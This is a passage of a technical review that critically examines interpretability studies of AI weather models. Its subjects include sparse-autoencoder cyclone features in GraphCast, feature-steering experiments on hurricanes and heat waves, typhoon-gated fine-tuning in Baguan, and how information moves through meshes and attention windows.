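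Liu and colleagues also used the reference dictionary to decide how many features to examine. After inspecting its results, they chose four, the smallest group that included several features correlated positively with pressure structure and several correlated negatively, so the mix of signs in that dictionary is not a finding. They kept the number at four for the other 79 dictionaries, which makes those a fairer test.

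Even so, it is not clear what result would have counted against the pattern. With four features, the effective number can only lie between 1 and 4, and the values for pressure structure range from 1.16, where one feature accounts for nearly everything, to 2.88, where about three contribute. Liu and colleagues treat both as the same organization. Repeating the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights would give a useful baseline. In a similar control on a language model, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialized GPT-2 and found that the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic methods could still find plausible descriptions for many features.

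Liu and colleagues did not match features between dictionaries, so we don't know whether the five leading features point in nearly the same direction. Their dictionaries are public, so the comparison would be easy. If the directions had high cosine similarity, GraphCast's cyclone feature would be stable in the usual sense. If they differed but the leading features from each training run spanned the same subspace, it would be better to analyze the subspace as a whole than to label any one direction "cyclone".

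All 80 dictionaries have the same size and sparsity, so the problem that Leask and colleagues raised remains open. A larger dictionary might split the leading feature by region or combine it with a storm's strength. Either change would alter the effective numbers. The dictionaries also all come from one trained copy of GraphCast. Findings that are consistent across seeds do not depend on one run of the autoencoder, but a second GraphCast trained from different starting weights might represent cyclones differently.

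### From the present storm to the storm six hours later

Cyclone features also recur at every layer. In the reference training, the leading feature at each of the 16 layers had a median correlation with pressure structure between 0.379 and 0.741. The leading features from the other four seeds also had positive correlations at every layer. But the layers are not independent tests, because they share a residual stream.

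A more interesting result concerns time. Liu and colleagues took the leading feature at each layer, kept its activation fixed, and compared it with the cyclone at the present time $t$ and at $t + 6$ hours, the time of the forecast:

| | Better match with the present storm | Better match with the storm six hours later |
|---|---|---|
| Position | layers 1–7 (or no difference) | layers 8–16 |
| Pressure structure | layers 1–8 | layers 9–16 |

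These are medians over time and over the five seeds. For intensity, the typical difference stayed close to zero at all depths.

The test should be able to detect this shift. A cyclone moving at 5 m/s travels 108 km in six hours, roughly the distance between neighboring mesh nodes. If its footprint has a radius of 200 km, a feature that marked the present footprint perfectly would have an F1 of about two-thirds against the later one. The result is also more convincing because the researchers chose each leading feature for its match with the present storm, which should have favored the present footprint over the later one.

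The shift agrees with Beylich and colleagues' finding that forecasts decoded from intermediate states improve gradually. It adds evidence that doesn't depend on a translator fitted to the model's final state.

A feature that covers both the storm's present and later footprints would match them about equally well without marking any position in between, so the switch near the middle of the processor does not mean that layer 8 represents the weather three hours ahead. The late features may also respond to the predicted fall in pressure ahead of the cyclone, which lies closer to the storm's later position. Storms that turn sharply would test how much forecasting is involved, because features that follow the new course reflect more than a continuation of the storm's recent movement.

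### Atmospheric rivers and other forecasters

There is less evidence on recurrence for other types of weather. According to Liu and colleagues, the intensity-tracking features that Mathai and colleagues found in *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (October 2026) persist across the processor's layers. Liu and colleagues add that earlier sparse-autoencoder studies of GraphCast trained only one autoencoder per layer, so the effect of the seed on atmospheric-river features has not been tested. The effect could be larger than for cyclones, because atmospheric rivers are long and less compact, so a dictionary can divide them among features in more ways.

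Whether the same features appear in other forecasters is also unknown. Gu and Last leave that question to future work.

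## Changing a feature and watching the forecast

GraphCast might compute a cyclone feature without using it in the forecast, even if the feature appears in every dictionary. To test this, researchers change the feature during a run and compare the result with an unchanged run from the same starting weather. Apart from tiny numerical differences, any change in the forecast must come from the edit. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that generate video. It takes random seeds that produce a ball rolling left, then reruns the model from each seed while pushing the internal state in the direction that a probe associates with rolling right. Since the seed is the same, the push must be the cause if the ball now rolls right.

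It is harder to establish what the edited feature represents. Many directions in latent space may affect a storm's strength, so a single successful edit is weak evidence unless it is compared with similar edits along other directions.

### Editing one feature during a rollout

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a latent vector exactly. If researchers replaced the vector $v$ with an edited reconstruction, part of the change in the forecast would come from the reconstruction error. MacMillan and Ouellette avoid this by splitting the vector into the reconstruction $\hat{v}$ and the error:

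$$v = \hat{v} + (v - \hat{v})$$

They multiply the activation of one feature by $1 + \gamma$, decode, and add the old error back. All the other terms cancel, so the edit amounts to

$$v_{\mathrm{mod}} = v + \gamma\, \alpha_j\, w_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's activation at that node and $w_j$ is its direction. If the activation is 10, setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 adds 5 units of the direction, and setting it to −0.5 takes 5 away. A value of −1 removes the feature, which is what Hu and colleagues did in the air-pollution version of Aurora. The remaining layers and the decoder then run as usual. In a rollout, the changed forecast becomes the next input, and the researchers repeat the edit at every step.

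This kind of edit does nothing at nodes where the feature is inactive, so it can strengthen or weaken a storm that GraphCast already represents, but it cannot start one over a calm ocean. Adding a fixed amount of the feature's direction, even where the feature is inactive, could in principle create a storm, but it is also more likely to produce latent vectors unlike any that arose during training.

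### Hurricane Ida at seven strengths

MacMillan and Ouellette edited their cyclone feature, 3243, at layer 8, using seven values of $\gamma$: −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. For each value, they ran GraphCast for 40 steps, or ten days, from 12:00 UTC on August 28, 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly into a Category 4 storm.

Higher values produced a stronger maximum wind and a lower minimum sea-level pressure. At 0.5, Ida intensified to an unphysical strength. At the other settings, it kept roughly its usual path and died out after landfall. MacMillan and Ouellette report that all the other cyclones they tried responded similarly, but they show results only for Ida.

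The runaway probably comes from feedback. A stronger storm in the forecast activates the feature more strongly at the next step, which makes the next edit larger. If each step passed on the whole increase, a 5% edit would multiply the activation by $1.05^{40} \approx 7$ over ten days, and a 50% edit would multiply it by about 11 million. Ida stayed realistic with 5% and 10% edits, so GraphCast must have damped most of the increase between steps, but the damping was evidently too weak at 50%.

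The steady trend across the seven runs is weaker evidence than it looks. A smooth function responds almost linearly to small edits, so almost any direction that affects the storm at all would give a steady trend one way or the other. It is more informative that strengthening the feature made Ida stronger rather than weaker, and that small edits were enough. But judging how small they were requires a comparison with edits of the same size in other directions, which MacMillan and Ouellette do not report.

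### Three checks of physical balance

MacMillan and Ouellette also tested whether the edited forecasts obeyed physical constraints. Hydrostatic balance relates the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature, because warm air takes up more room:

$$\bar{T}_v = \frac{g\, \Delta Z}{R_d \ln(p_{\mathrm{bottom}}/p_{\mathrm{top}})}$$

$\bar{T}_v$ is the layer's average virtual temperature (temperature adjusted for moisture), $\Delta Z$ is its thickness, $g$ is gravity and $R_d = 287$ is the gas constant of dry air. For example, if the air between 600 and 500 hPa is 1,400 m thick, its average virtual temperature must be about 262 K. If the forecast has 264 K there, the residual is 2 K. ERA5 itself is off by around 0.1 K at 500 hPa, and the balance may not hold well near a hurricane, where air accelerates upward.

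Conservation of mass gives another constraint:

$$\nabla_h \cdot \mathbf{u}_h + \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial p} = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_h$ is the horizontal wind and $\omega$ is the vertical velocity in pressure coordinates. Where air flows together horizontally, it has to leave vertically.

The last check is specific to cyclones. Around the eye, the inward push of the pressure gradient roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

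$$g \frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{u^2}{r} + f u$$

where $u$ is the wind speed around the eye, $r$ is the distance from it, $f$ is the Coriolis parameter and $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface. At 25 degrees north and 100 km from the eye, a wind of 40 m/s requires the surface to rise by about 1.9 m per kilometer outward. A wind of 44 m/s requires about 2.25 m. The wind is 10% stronger but the slope is almost 20% steeper, so an edit that simply scaled both fields by the same amount would break the balance.

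Mass continuity and hydrostatic balance largely held in the edited forecasts of Ida. For moderate values of $\gamma$, the wind calculated from the pressure gradient also stayed close to the forecast wind.

MacMillan and Ouellette raise an important doubt about these checks. The later layers of a language model can often compensate for damage to an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. GraphCast has eight more layers and a decoder after the edit, and the whole model processes the changed weather again at every later step. It was trained to produce forecasts that resemble ERA5, where wind and pressure are close to balance. If an edit only lowered the pressure in the eye, the rest of the model might well supply the matching wind. The balance would then be evidence about GraphCast as a whole, and very little about feature 3243.

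One way to test this is to lower the pressure in Ida's eye directly in the input, leave the wind unchanged, and see how quickly the forecast restores the balance between pressure and wind. If it does so within a step or two, the checks cannot support the claim that the feature contains a physically complete concept of a cyclone. Checking the edited forecast after six hours would also help, because GraphCast has less time to correct an imbalance.

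The Ida experiment doesn't resolve the researchers' earlier worry that the feature might respond only to fast rotation, either. Strengthening a pure rotation feature would probably also produce stronger winds and lower pressure. A better test would be to edit the feature in a winter storm that rotates equally fast, if the feature is active there. A tropical-cyclone feature should make such a storm more tropical, with a warm core, rather than just stronger.

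### Adding and removing vortices in a physics model

Experiments on a model outside meteorology show some of the same problems more clearly. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) edited the latent states of Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of fluids and other physical systems. They averaged the states over flows with vortices, subtracted the average over smooth flows, and used the difference as a vortex direction. Adding this direction to the states for a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from the states for a flow with vortices made the flow smooth.

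Fear and colleagues consider the first result more convincing. Walrus predicts changes rather than complete states, so subtracting the direction might only push the predicted changes toward zero and leave the simulation in its smooth initial state, whatever the direction represents. GraphCast also predicts changes, so if removing a feature weakens a storm's development, the feature may represent something about storms, or removing it may only have made the forecast more like persistence.

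When the initial flow was already close to forming a vortex, a small push was enough and all the fields looked reasonable. When the flow was further from that point, Fear and colleagues needed a much stronger push, which completely distorted the velocity and pressure fields. In another run, subtracting the direction inverted the pressure pattern, whereas a simple loss of vorticity would have flattened it.

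The vortex direction even produced spirals in a simulation of two reacting chemicals, which has no fluid motion. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may represent rotation abstractly, but the direction might equally represent spiral shapes. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus starts a vortex in a valid way and then simulates it correctly, follows altered but consistent physics, or merely makes the output look more like a vortex.

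### Removing storm features from seven cyclones

In November 2026, Gu and Last extended the Ida experiment to seven cyclones that intensified rapidly (Ida, Michael, Haishen, Goni, Haiyan, Patricia and Wilma). They chose these storms because GraphCast tends to underpredict how far the central pressure falls during rapid intensification. They ran each forecast for 96 hours.

They used MacMillan and Ouellette's layer-8 dictionary but not its cyclone feature. Instead they edited feature 2401, which is associated with rising air and which they call a convection feature, and feature 3316, which is associated with rotation at low levels. Their formula changes only the part of the activation that exceeds its normal level:

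$$\alpha' = \alpha + (s - 1)\, \max(\alpha - \alpha_{\mathrm{normal}},\, 0)$$

$\alpha_{\mathrm{normal}}$ is the typical activation at the same place and time of year on days without a storm, and $s$ is the scaling factor. Suppose the activation is 10 and the normal level is 4. The excess is 6, so a factor of 2 gives $10 + 6 = 16$. A factor of 0 removes the excess and leaves the normal activation of 4. Doubling the feature with MacMillan and Ouellette's method would turn 10 into 20, and would also double the feature in ordinary weather.

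Gu and Last applied the edit at every step to all nodes within 1,500 km of the storm's initial center, and this circle did not move with the storm. A cyclone that travels at 5 m/s covers about 1,700 km in 96 hours, so a fast storm could leave the circle before the end of the run. This may explain some of the differences between storms.

Removing the excess of the convection feature reduced the predicted deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa. For the vorticity feature, the median reduction was 3.0 hPa. For three control features that are active about as often as the convection features across the globe, the median effect was less than 0.1 hPa.

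Inside the storm, according to Gu and Last, the control features reach only about 2% of the level of the convection features, so removing them changes the latent state very little. If a control feature had the same effect per unit of activation as the convection feature, removing it would have an effect of about $0.02 \times 2.5 = 0.05$ hPa, which is also less than 0.1 hPa. The control shows that editing just any feature of similar overall frequency does not produce the effect, but it can't show that the convection feature matters more than other features that are strongly active in a cyclone.

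### Amplifying the same features

If removing these features weakens a storm, amplifying them might correct GraphCast forecasts that make storms too weak. Gu and Last amplified the features by factors from 1.25 to 3 and measured the error in minimum sea-level pressure against ERA5 while the storm intensified. With the best factor for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced the error by a median of 51%, and amplifying the vorticity feature reduced it by 42%.

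These figures are optimistic because Gu and Last chose each factor after seeing the result. They could always choose to leave the forecast unchanged, so the best setting could never look worse than no edit, and even a useless feature would show some improvement by chance. They therefore added a stricter test, in which they chose the factor for each storm using only the other six storms. They compared the results with an ordinary bias correction, which adds the average error of the other six forecasts at each lead time to the predicted pressure.

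The table shows the errors in hPa. The unmodified values come from the convection runs.

| Storm | Unmodified | Convection, best factor | Convection, factor from other storms | Vorticity, factor from other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
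| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

In the stricter test, changing the convection feature gave a median error of 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa of the unmodified forecasts. The change reduced the error for five of the seven storms, though only trivially for Patricia, but it made Haishen and Haiyan far too deep. The best factor ranged from 1.25 for Haiyan to 3 for three other storms, so no single value works for all of them.

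The vorticity feature did much better, with a median error of 2.54 hPa. For every storm, the factor chosen from the other six was 3. As this was the highest factor they tried, a higher one might have done better. Bias correction reached 2.28 hPa and had the lowest error in four storms, while the vorticity feature had the lowest in the other three. So a simple statistical correction does about as well as editing the model, at least for the central pressure. The edit has the advantage of changing the whole storm, including its winds, and not just the central pressure.

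The choice of storms favors both methods. All seven intensified rapidly, and GraphCast underpredicts such storms, so almost any change that deepens a cyclone will tend to reduce the error. Ordinary cyclones would be a harder test, because a correction that helps with Wilma might worsen the forecast of a storm that stays weak. Gu and Last also doubled a group of three convection features in five Southern Hemisphere storms. The error fell by 70%, 38%, 30% and 5% in four storms and rose by 9% in the other. These results are easier to trust than the 51% figure because they used the same factor for every storm.

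ERA5, the target for these forecasts, makes the seven storms too weak because of its coarse resolution, with minimum pressures more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. An edit that reduces the error by 4 hPa brings GraphCast closer to ERA5 but leaves most of the gap to the real storm. The edited forecasts of Haishen and Haiyan that were too deep compared with ERA5 may have been closer to reality than the unedited ones. Scoring the forecasts against measured pressures, which Gu and Last suggest as future work, could change the ranking of the methods.

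### The cyclone feature's response

Gu and Last also doubled groups of three convection or vorticity features during the Ida forecast and measured the effect on the cyclone feature, 3243. After 48 hours, its total activation around the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean was up to 65% higher than in the unmodified run. It reached 163 with the convection group and 190 with the vorticity group. When GraphCast received the true ERA5 state at every step instead of its own forecast, the total was 213.

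They take this as a link between the edited features and GraphCast's internal representation of cyclones. But feature 3243 responds to the weather in the input, and by then the input contained a stronger storm, so any edit that deepened Ida would probably have raised the feature's activation at the following steps. Measuring the feature at layers 9 to 16 within the first step, before the forecast becomes an input, would test the link more directly, but would require dictionaries for those layers, like those Liu and colleagues trained.

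Another experiment used no features. For six storms, Gu and Last calculated the average difference between the latent states of the run with true ERA5 inputs and those of the ordinary forecast, then added it to the forecast of the seventh. This reduced the error in five of seven cases. A storm's own difference should be a more accurate correction, but adding it helped in only four. They consider the test inconclusive. If a more accurate correction does no better than a rough one, the benefit may come from making storms deeper in general.

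### Steering a heat-wave feature in SONNY

The abstract of Cheon's KAN-SAE paper describes a typhoon feature "confirmed by causal steering experiments". But all the steering experiments in the paper are on the European heat-wave feature, 590. The evidence for the typhoon feature, 831, is that it was active in the right place during Typhoon Mangkhut, so whether SONNY uses it to forecast typhoons remains untested.

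For the heat wave, Cheon used the additive type of edit:

$$\tilde{x} = x + c\, w_{590}$$

The strength $c$ ran from 0 to 2, and the test covered 24-hour forecasts for June 25–29, 2019. At $c = 2$, the average temperature over Europe rose by 1.42 K, and parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula warmed by more than 3 K. There was almost no change elsewhere. The height of the 500 hPa surface also changed, and sea-level pressure fell.

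Cheon finds a nearly linear relationship between the strength of the edit and warming ($r^2 > 0.99$) and concludes that the feature encodes heat-wave intensity on a continuous scale. However, the edit takes place in the last full-width block of SONNY, where little processing remains before the output. If the remaining steps are close to linear, editing along any direction, even a meaningless one, will produce a straight line.

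The geographic pattern could be stronger evidence, but that depends on which patches received the push, which Cheon does not specify. If only the patches over Europe did, the warming would stay mostly in Europe whatever the direction represented. A local response to pushing every patch on the globe would be much more interesting, because the same push must then have had different effects in different places.

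The fall in sea-level pressure is hard to use as evidence either way. Cheon explains it as a thermal low, which forms when hot ground heats the air above it. But the heat wave occurred under a blocking high, which could equally have explained a rise in pressure. The study did not test a random direction of the same length for comparison, which would have taken little compute and addressed most of these questions.

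### Concept-gated fine-tuning for typhoons

Features can also determine where a correction applies, without being the thing that changes. In March 2026, Ren and colleagues used them in this way to improve the Baguan model's typhoon forecasts. Ordinary fine-tuning on typhoons can make forecasts of everyday weather worse. Their method, Targeted Concept Tuning (TaCT), adds a correction only where certain features are active:

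1. They trained a TopK dictionary of 15,360 features on Baguan's 18th layer, with 320 features active at a time.
2. For 438 typhoon cases from 2021, they searched for small changes to the active features that would have reduced the forecast error. A penalty on the total change kept the number of altered features low.
3. They selected the features that needed the largest changes on average.
4. They added a small trainable network that adjusts the latent vector, with a gate that opens only where at least one selected feature exceeds a threshold.

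The gated adjustment is

$$\Delta h = \begin{cases} A(h) & \text{if } z_i > \beta_i \text{ for any selected feature } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the latent vector, $A$ is the trainable network, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its threshold. The adjustment doesn't have to follow the direction of the feature that opened the gate. An improvement therefore shows that the features are useful for locating errors, but not that they play the role their names suggest.

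Ren and colleagues tested the method on typhoons and hurricanes from 2022. They report that it reduced error in 72-hour forecasts by 9.3% for minimum pressure and 4.8% for maximum wind. Forecasts of other variables stayed about the same or improved slightly, while LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, made some of them a little worse.

They also compared several baselines on the error in minimum pressure, averaged over three ocean basins. The values are in pascals, and 100 Pa is 1 hPa:

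| Method | Average error (Pa) |
|---|---|
| Baguan without changes | 93.97 |
| LoREFT, which edits internal states at fixed positions | 93.89 |
| LoRA, fine-tuned on typhoons | 89.23 |
| Adapter without a gate, fine-tuned on typhoons | 88.74 |
| TaCT with randomly chosen features | 93.92 |
| TaCT with features that are more active in typhoons | 88.08 |
| TaCT with features from the error search | 86.54 |

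The improvement over the original model is 7.9%, or about 0.07 hPa. Gu and Last's errors are much larger, but they can't be compared with these figures, which seem to apply to forecasts only six hours ahead.

With random features, the error is almost the same as for the unchanged model. A randomly chosen feature is probably inactive in most typhoons, so its gate would stay closed and the correction would rarely apply. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that the search found something special about the selected features. Choosing features only because they are more active in typhoons achieves about four-fifths of the full improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from applying the correction near typhoons. A gate that opened wherever the input pressure was unusually low would be a useful baseline, since it would need no dictionary.

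The error search may still add something, but the evidence is weak. It beats the simpler selection by 1.5 Pa, but when Ren and colleagues repeated their method with three random seeds, the averages over the basins varied by 3 Pa, from 84.8 to 87.8 Pa. All three are better than the simpler selection's 88.08 Pa, for which they give only one result.

Their results for individual features do not clearly favor the selected ones either. The fine-tuned model's error was 6.5% lower when the selected feature named for the edge of the polar vortex was active. For two features that the search did not select, the reductions were 7.0% and 8.8%.

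### States outside the normal range

All of these edits can produce latent vectors that never occur in an ordinary run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such vectors are common across many intervention methods, and that they may be harmless or seriously misleading depending on how the network responds to them.

Suppose that one direction in GraphCast represents rotation and another represents low pressure, and that the two always have equal values in real cyclones, such as (2, 2) or (5, 5). Raising only the rotation turns (5, 5) into (8, 5). If the later layers respond only to the sum, they respond as they would to a storm at (6.5, 6.5), and the edit shows fairly accurately how they work in normal forecasts. But a layer may also respond to the difference between the two, which is always zero in real weather. The edit then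 triggers a response that plays no part in normal forecasts, and researchers could mistake that response for the feature's function.

Small edits reduce this risk. The Ida edit at $\gamma = 0.05$ is therefore better evidence than the one at 0.5, even though its effect is smaller. Researchers could also check whether an edited vector lies within the range of natural ones, for instance by comparing its activation with the highest values in real storms. In the earlier example, Gu and Last's factor of 3 turns an activation of 10 into 22, which may be higher than any that GraphCast produces unedited.

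### Random directions and matched features

A control edit should match the real one in everything except the property being tested. Random directions of the same length test whether the size of the edit alone could explain its effect. Gu and Last ran five of them, but only for the group of three convection features, not for the single features behind their main results. Five is also a small number, because if the real direction were just another random one, it would still have the largest effect of the six one time in six. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of language models, also started with five random directions but extended the test to 50 at one setting, which reduces that chance to one in 51, or about 2%.

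Random directions, however, are a fairly easy control to beat. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with any given feature, so adding it barely changes the latent state along the directions that describe a storm. Gu and Last point out that it may also push the state outside its normal range, so they sensibly added real features as controls. But they matched these features on how often they are active over the whole globe, which left them almost inactive inside the storm.

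A better-matched comparison would use features that are equally active in the same cyclone but have different labels, such as humidity or the change of wind with height. Researchers would scale each edit to the same length at each node and compare the changes in central pressure. If the convection feature had a much larger effect than the others, it would have a special role in the storm's development. If they all had similar effects, GraphCast's forecast would depend on the general pattern of activity in a cyclone, and the label "convection" would describe when the feature is active rather than what it does.

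## How information moves through meshes, attention windows and spectral layers

Probes, dictionaries and edits mostly work on the latent vector at one location. A weather model must also carry information between locations, because tomorrow's weather in Paris depends on today's weather over the Atlantic. GraphCast does this with messages along the edges of its mesh, Aurora and ArchesWeather with attention inside windows, and FourCastNet's successors partly with filters that act on wave components. Researchers have studied these mechanisms much less than the vectors, and most of the direct evidence comes from a few ablations in GraphCast.

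### The multi-scale mesh

An icosahedron has $V = 12$ nodes, $E = 30$ edges and $F = 20$ faces. Each refinement step puts a new node in the middle of every edge, which splits each edge in two and each face in four. It also adds three new edges inside every old face:

$$V' = V + E, \qquad E' = 2E + 3F, \qquad F' = 4F$$

Every face has three edges and every edge belongs to two faces, so $3F = 2E$ and therefore $E' = 4E$. After $r$ steps,

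$$E_r = 30 \times 4^r, \qquad V_r = 12 + 30\,(1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{r-1}) = 10 \times 4^r + 2$$

Six steps give $10 \times 4{,}096 + 2 = 40{,}962$ nodes. GraphCast keeps the edges of all seven meshes and uses each in both directions, so the total is

$$2 \times 30 \times (1 + 4 + \dots + 4^6) = 60 \times \frac{4^7 - 1}{3} = 327{,}660$$

The nodes differ greatly in how well connected they are:

| Step that adds the node | Number of nodes | Incoming edges per node | Longest edges (approximate) |
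|---|---|---|---|
| Original icosahedron | 12 | 35 | 7,000 km |
| 1 | 30 | 36 | 3,800 km |
| 2 | 120 | 30 | 1,900 km |
| 3 | 480 | 24 | 960 km |
| 4 | 1,920 | 18 | 480 km |
| 5 | 7,680 | 12 | 240 km |
| 6 | 30,720 | 6 | 120 km |

Three-quarters of the nodes in GraphCast's mesh have only six short edges. But each node added when the mesh is refined has edges to two nodes that were already there, so information can get from any node to one of the 12 corners of the original icosahedron in at most six moves. It can cross the icosahedron in at most three more and reach any other node in at most another six. GraphCast has 16 layers, one more than the 15 moves this takes at most, so every node can in principle influence every other node within one six-hour forecast step. With the shortest edges alone, information would travel only about 1,900 km in 16 layers.

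It is less clear why GraphCast needs this reach. Air in a 50 m/s jet stream travels about 1,100 km in six hours, a distance the short edges could cover, although pressure waves travel faster. Intermediate decoding also showed that GraphCast can forecast large-scale waves fairly well without any exchange between nodes.

### Features locked to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette trained their dictionary as if all nodes were equivalent, but some of its features follow the structure of the mesh rather than the weather. They consider these grid-locked features undesirable for interpretation, and leave open whether the features also harm the forecasts. Nodes with long-range connections may need a different representation from the rest, but ideally a model's physics would not depend on where its mesh nodes lie.

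Some grid-locking would probably occur even without training. GraphCast sums the incoming messages at each node, and an original corner receives 35 messages while most nodes receive six. This difference alone could give the corners distinctive vectors. A map of a feature's average activation would be enough to check whether the feature reflects only connectivity or marks a particular place, because a feature that reflects only connectivity should look much the same at all 12 corners.

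Gu and Last turned the idea of a grid-locked feature into a test. They shifted the input weather around the globe by 45, 90, 135, 180 and 270 degrees of longitude and calculated

$$s = \mathrm{corr}(\text{rotated}, \text{stays}) - \mathrm{corr}(\text{rotated}, \text{follows})$$

The first term compares the feature's activation after the shift with its original activation at the same nodes, and the second compares it with the original pattern moved along with the weather. A perfectly fixed feature whose pattern doesn't repeat around the globe scores about 1, and a feature that follows storms scores about −1. Gu and Last required a score of at least 0.5 for all five shifts, except those where moving a feature's original pattern left it looking much the same. Six of the 4,096 features passed.

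The test separates features that follow the weather from those that stay in place, but a feature can stay in place for reasons unrelated to the mesh. If GraphCast's fixed inputs, such as position and terrain, did not move with the weather, a feature that responded to longitude or mountains would also stay in place and pass the test.

### Removing a grid-locked feature

Gu and Last then set individual grid-locked features to zero throughout 48-hour forecasts from six starting dates in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Removing one such feature raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 1.50 m, or 19%, which implies an error of about 7.9 m with the feature intact. Removing a feature with similar coverage and a fixed pattern over land had almost no effect. Removing a vorticity feature also changed the global error little, although such features strongly affect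 individual storms.

They conclude that a feature can matter to the forecast without having a recognizable physical meaning. The evidence for this is good, but the 19% comes from a single feature. Many of the other grid-locked features had smaller effects, especially those that cover less of the globe, and the effects varied between weather variables.

The result also doesn't show that the feature carries information. Suppose its activation at some node is always between 9 and 11. Only the variation within that range carries information about the weather, but setting the activation to zero also removes an offset of about 10, which gives later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. Replacing the activation with its average, 10, would remove the information but keep the offset. If the forecast then stayed accurate, the feature would be a constant that GraphCast relies on, perhaps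 as a marker for certain nodes. Gu and Last used this kind of replacement for their storm features, which they returned to their normal level, but not for the grid-locked ones.

The size of the activations also matters for the controls. Gu and Last paired each grid-locked feature with another feature that had similar coverage and covered similarly connected nodes, which is sensible because a disturbance at a well-connected node can spread further. But they did not match the features on how strongly they were active, so removing the grid-locked feature may simply have changed the latent state more than removing its control did.

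### The relay hypothesis

Gu and Last offer one possible explanation, that grid-locked features relay information. A local feature such as vorticity would affect distant regions through them, because information passes between regions through the mesh nodes. Removing a grid-locked feature should then weaken the distant effects of amplifying the vorticity feature. In a preliminary test, removing grid-locked feature 2954 made almost no difference to the changes that the amplification produced.

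The test is weak evidence against the hypothesis. It covers one grid-locked feature, and other routes through the mesh may have carried the same information. The vorticity feature was also not an ideal choice, because its effects are mostly local and a relay may have had little to carry.

A feature with a nearly constant activation could not transmit changing weather by itself, but it could still affect how a node handles the messages that pass through it. To test this, researchers could change the weather in one region of the input and measure how the latent vectors far away respond, with and without the grid-locked feature. This would measure the transfer of information directly instead of inferring it from forecast errors.

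### Edge states

The messages between nodes depend on edge vectors, which no dictionary has covered. The GraphCast dictionaries from MacMillan and Ouellette (reused by Gu and Last) and from Liu and colleagues all describe nodes. Tempest and colleagues point out that every processor step updates the edges before the nodes.

MacMillan and Ouellette compare the edge vectors to an attention mask, meaning that the vectors may control how much information passes between two nodes. As a toy example, suppose a node represents a storm with the number 5, and its message to a neighbor is that number multiplied by a number on the edge. The message is 5 when the edge's number is 1, and 0 when it is 0. A dictionary of node vectors would describe the sending node identically in both cases, so it could not explain why the storm affected the neighbor in only one of them.

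Because the edges have their own residual stream, they can also store information. For example, information that an edge stores in layer 3 can reach a node in layer 9, where the resulting feature would seem to have no source in earlier layers if the dictionary covers only node vectors.

This is a problem for the steering experiments too. When researchers edit the nodes after layer 8, the edge vectors still reflect the original weather state. The later layers then combine edited nodes with unedited edges, which could partly undo the edit, so a feature's effect within a single step may be larger than these experiments suggest.

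Sampling one edge in eight would reduce edge storage to the same size as node storage, but three-quarters of the edges are the shortest length, and only 60 connect the original corners. A dictionary trained on a random sample would therefore contain very little about long-range transport. Sampling each edge length equally, or training a separate dictionary for each, would avoid this.

### Attention windows

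In a transformer, no fixed graph determines which places exchange information. The model calculates three vectors for each patch by multiplying its latent vector by learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value. For patches $i$ and $j$, the score $q_i \cdot k_j$ determines how much patch $i$ takes from patch $j$. In matrix form, the update is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^\top}{\sqrt{E}}\right) V$$

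The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, each a vector of length $E$. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so every patch receives a weighted average of the values.

Comparing all of Aurora's 259,200 latent vectors with one another would involve about 67 billion pairs, so Aurora compares them only within shifting local windows. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* (2026), which describes a regional forecaster with similar windows, explains that the shifts let information cross the previous window borders. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) lists Aurora's window size as 2 × 6 × 12, meaning two latent levels, six patches from north to south and twelve from west to east. Each window therefore has 144 vectors, which reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 1,800.

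At Aurora's finest resolution, an attention window covers 6 degrees of latitude and 12 of longitude. In the coarsest stages, the patches are four times as wide, so the same window covers 24 by 48 degrees. Most long-range exchange within a forecast step probably happens in these stages.

### Tiling in Aurora and ArchesWeather

The patches and windows leave visible traces in the forecasts that Beylich and colleagues decoded from intermediate states. In Aurora, the corrections from individual blocks can show a fine checkerboard at the scale of single patches. The tiles in ArchesWeather are larger, and Beylich and colleagues think they probably correspond to the attention windows. Decoding the states without translators also produced artifacts that followed the attention windows or GraphCast's graph.

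The two patterns may have different causes. Aurora's decoder turns each patch's vector into a 4 × 4 block of grid points without blending it with neighboring patches. Training has presumably made neighboring patches fit together in the finished forecast, but a state from the middle of the processor lacks the later corrections. The checkerboard could therefore come from decoding the state early rather than from how attention moves information.

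Aurora's patches are one degree wide, so a pattern that repeats in every patch has a wavenumber of 360. The last block's correction to the 10-meter wind has a similar average wavenumber, 357. This may be a coincidence, because the average covers all wavenumbers up to 639, and even a flat spectrum would give about 320. A narrow peak at 360 in the spectrum would show that the patches, rather than the weather, account for much of this correction.

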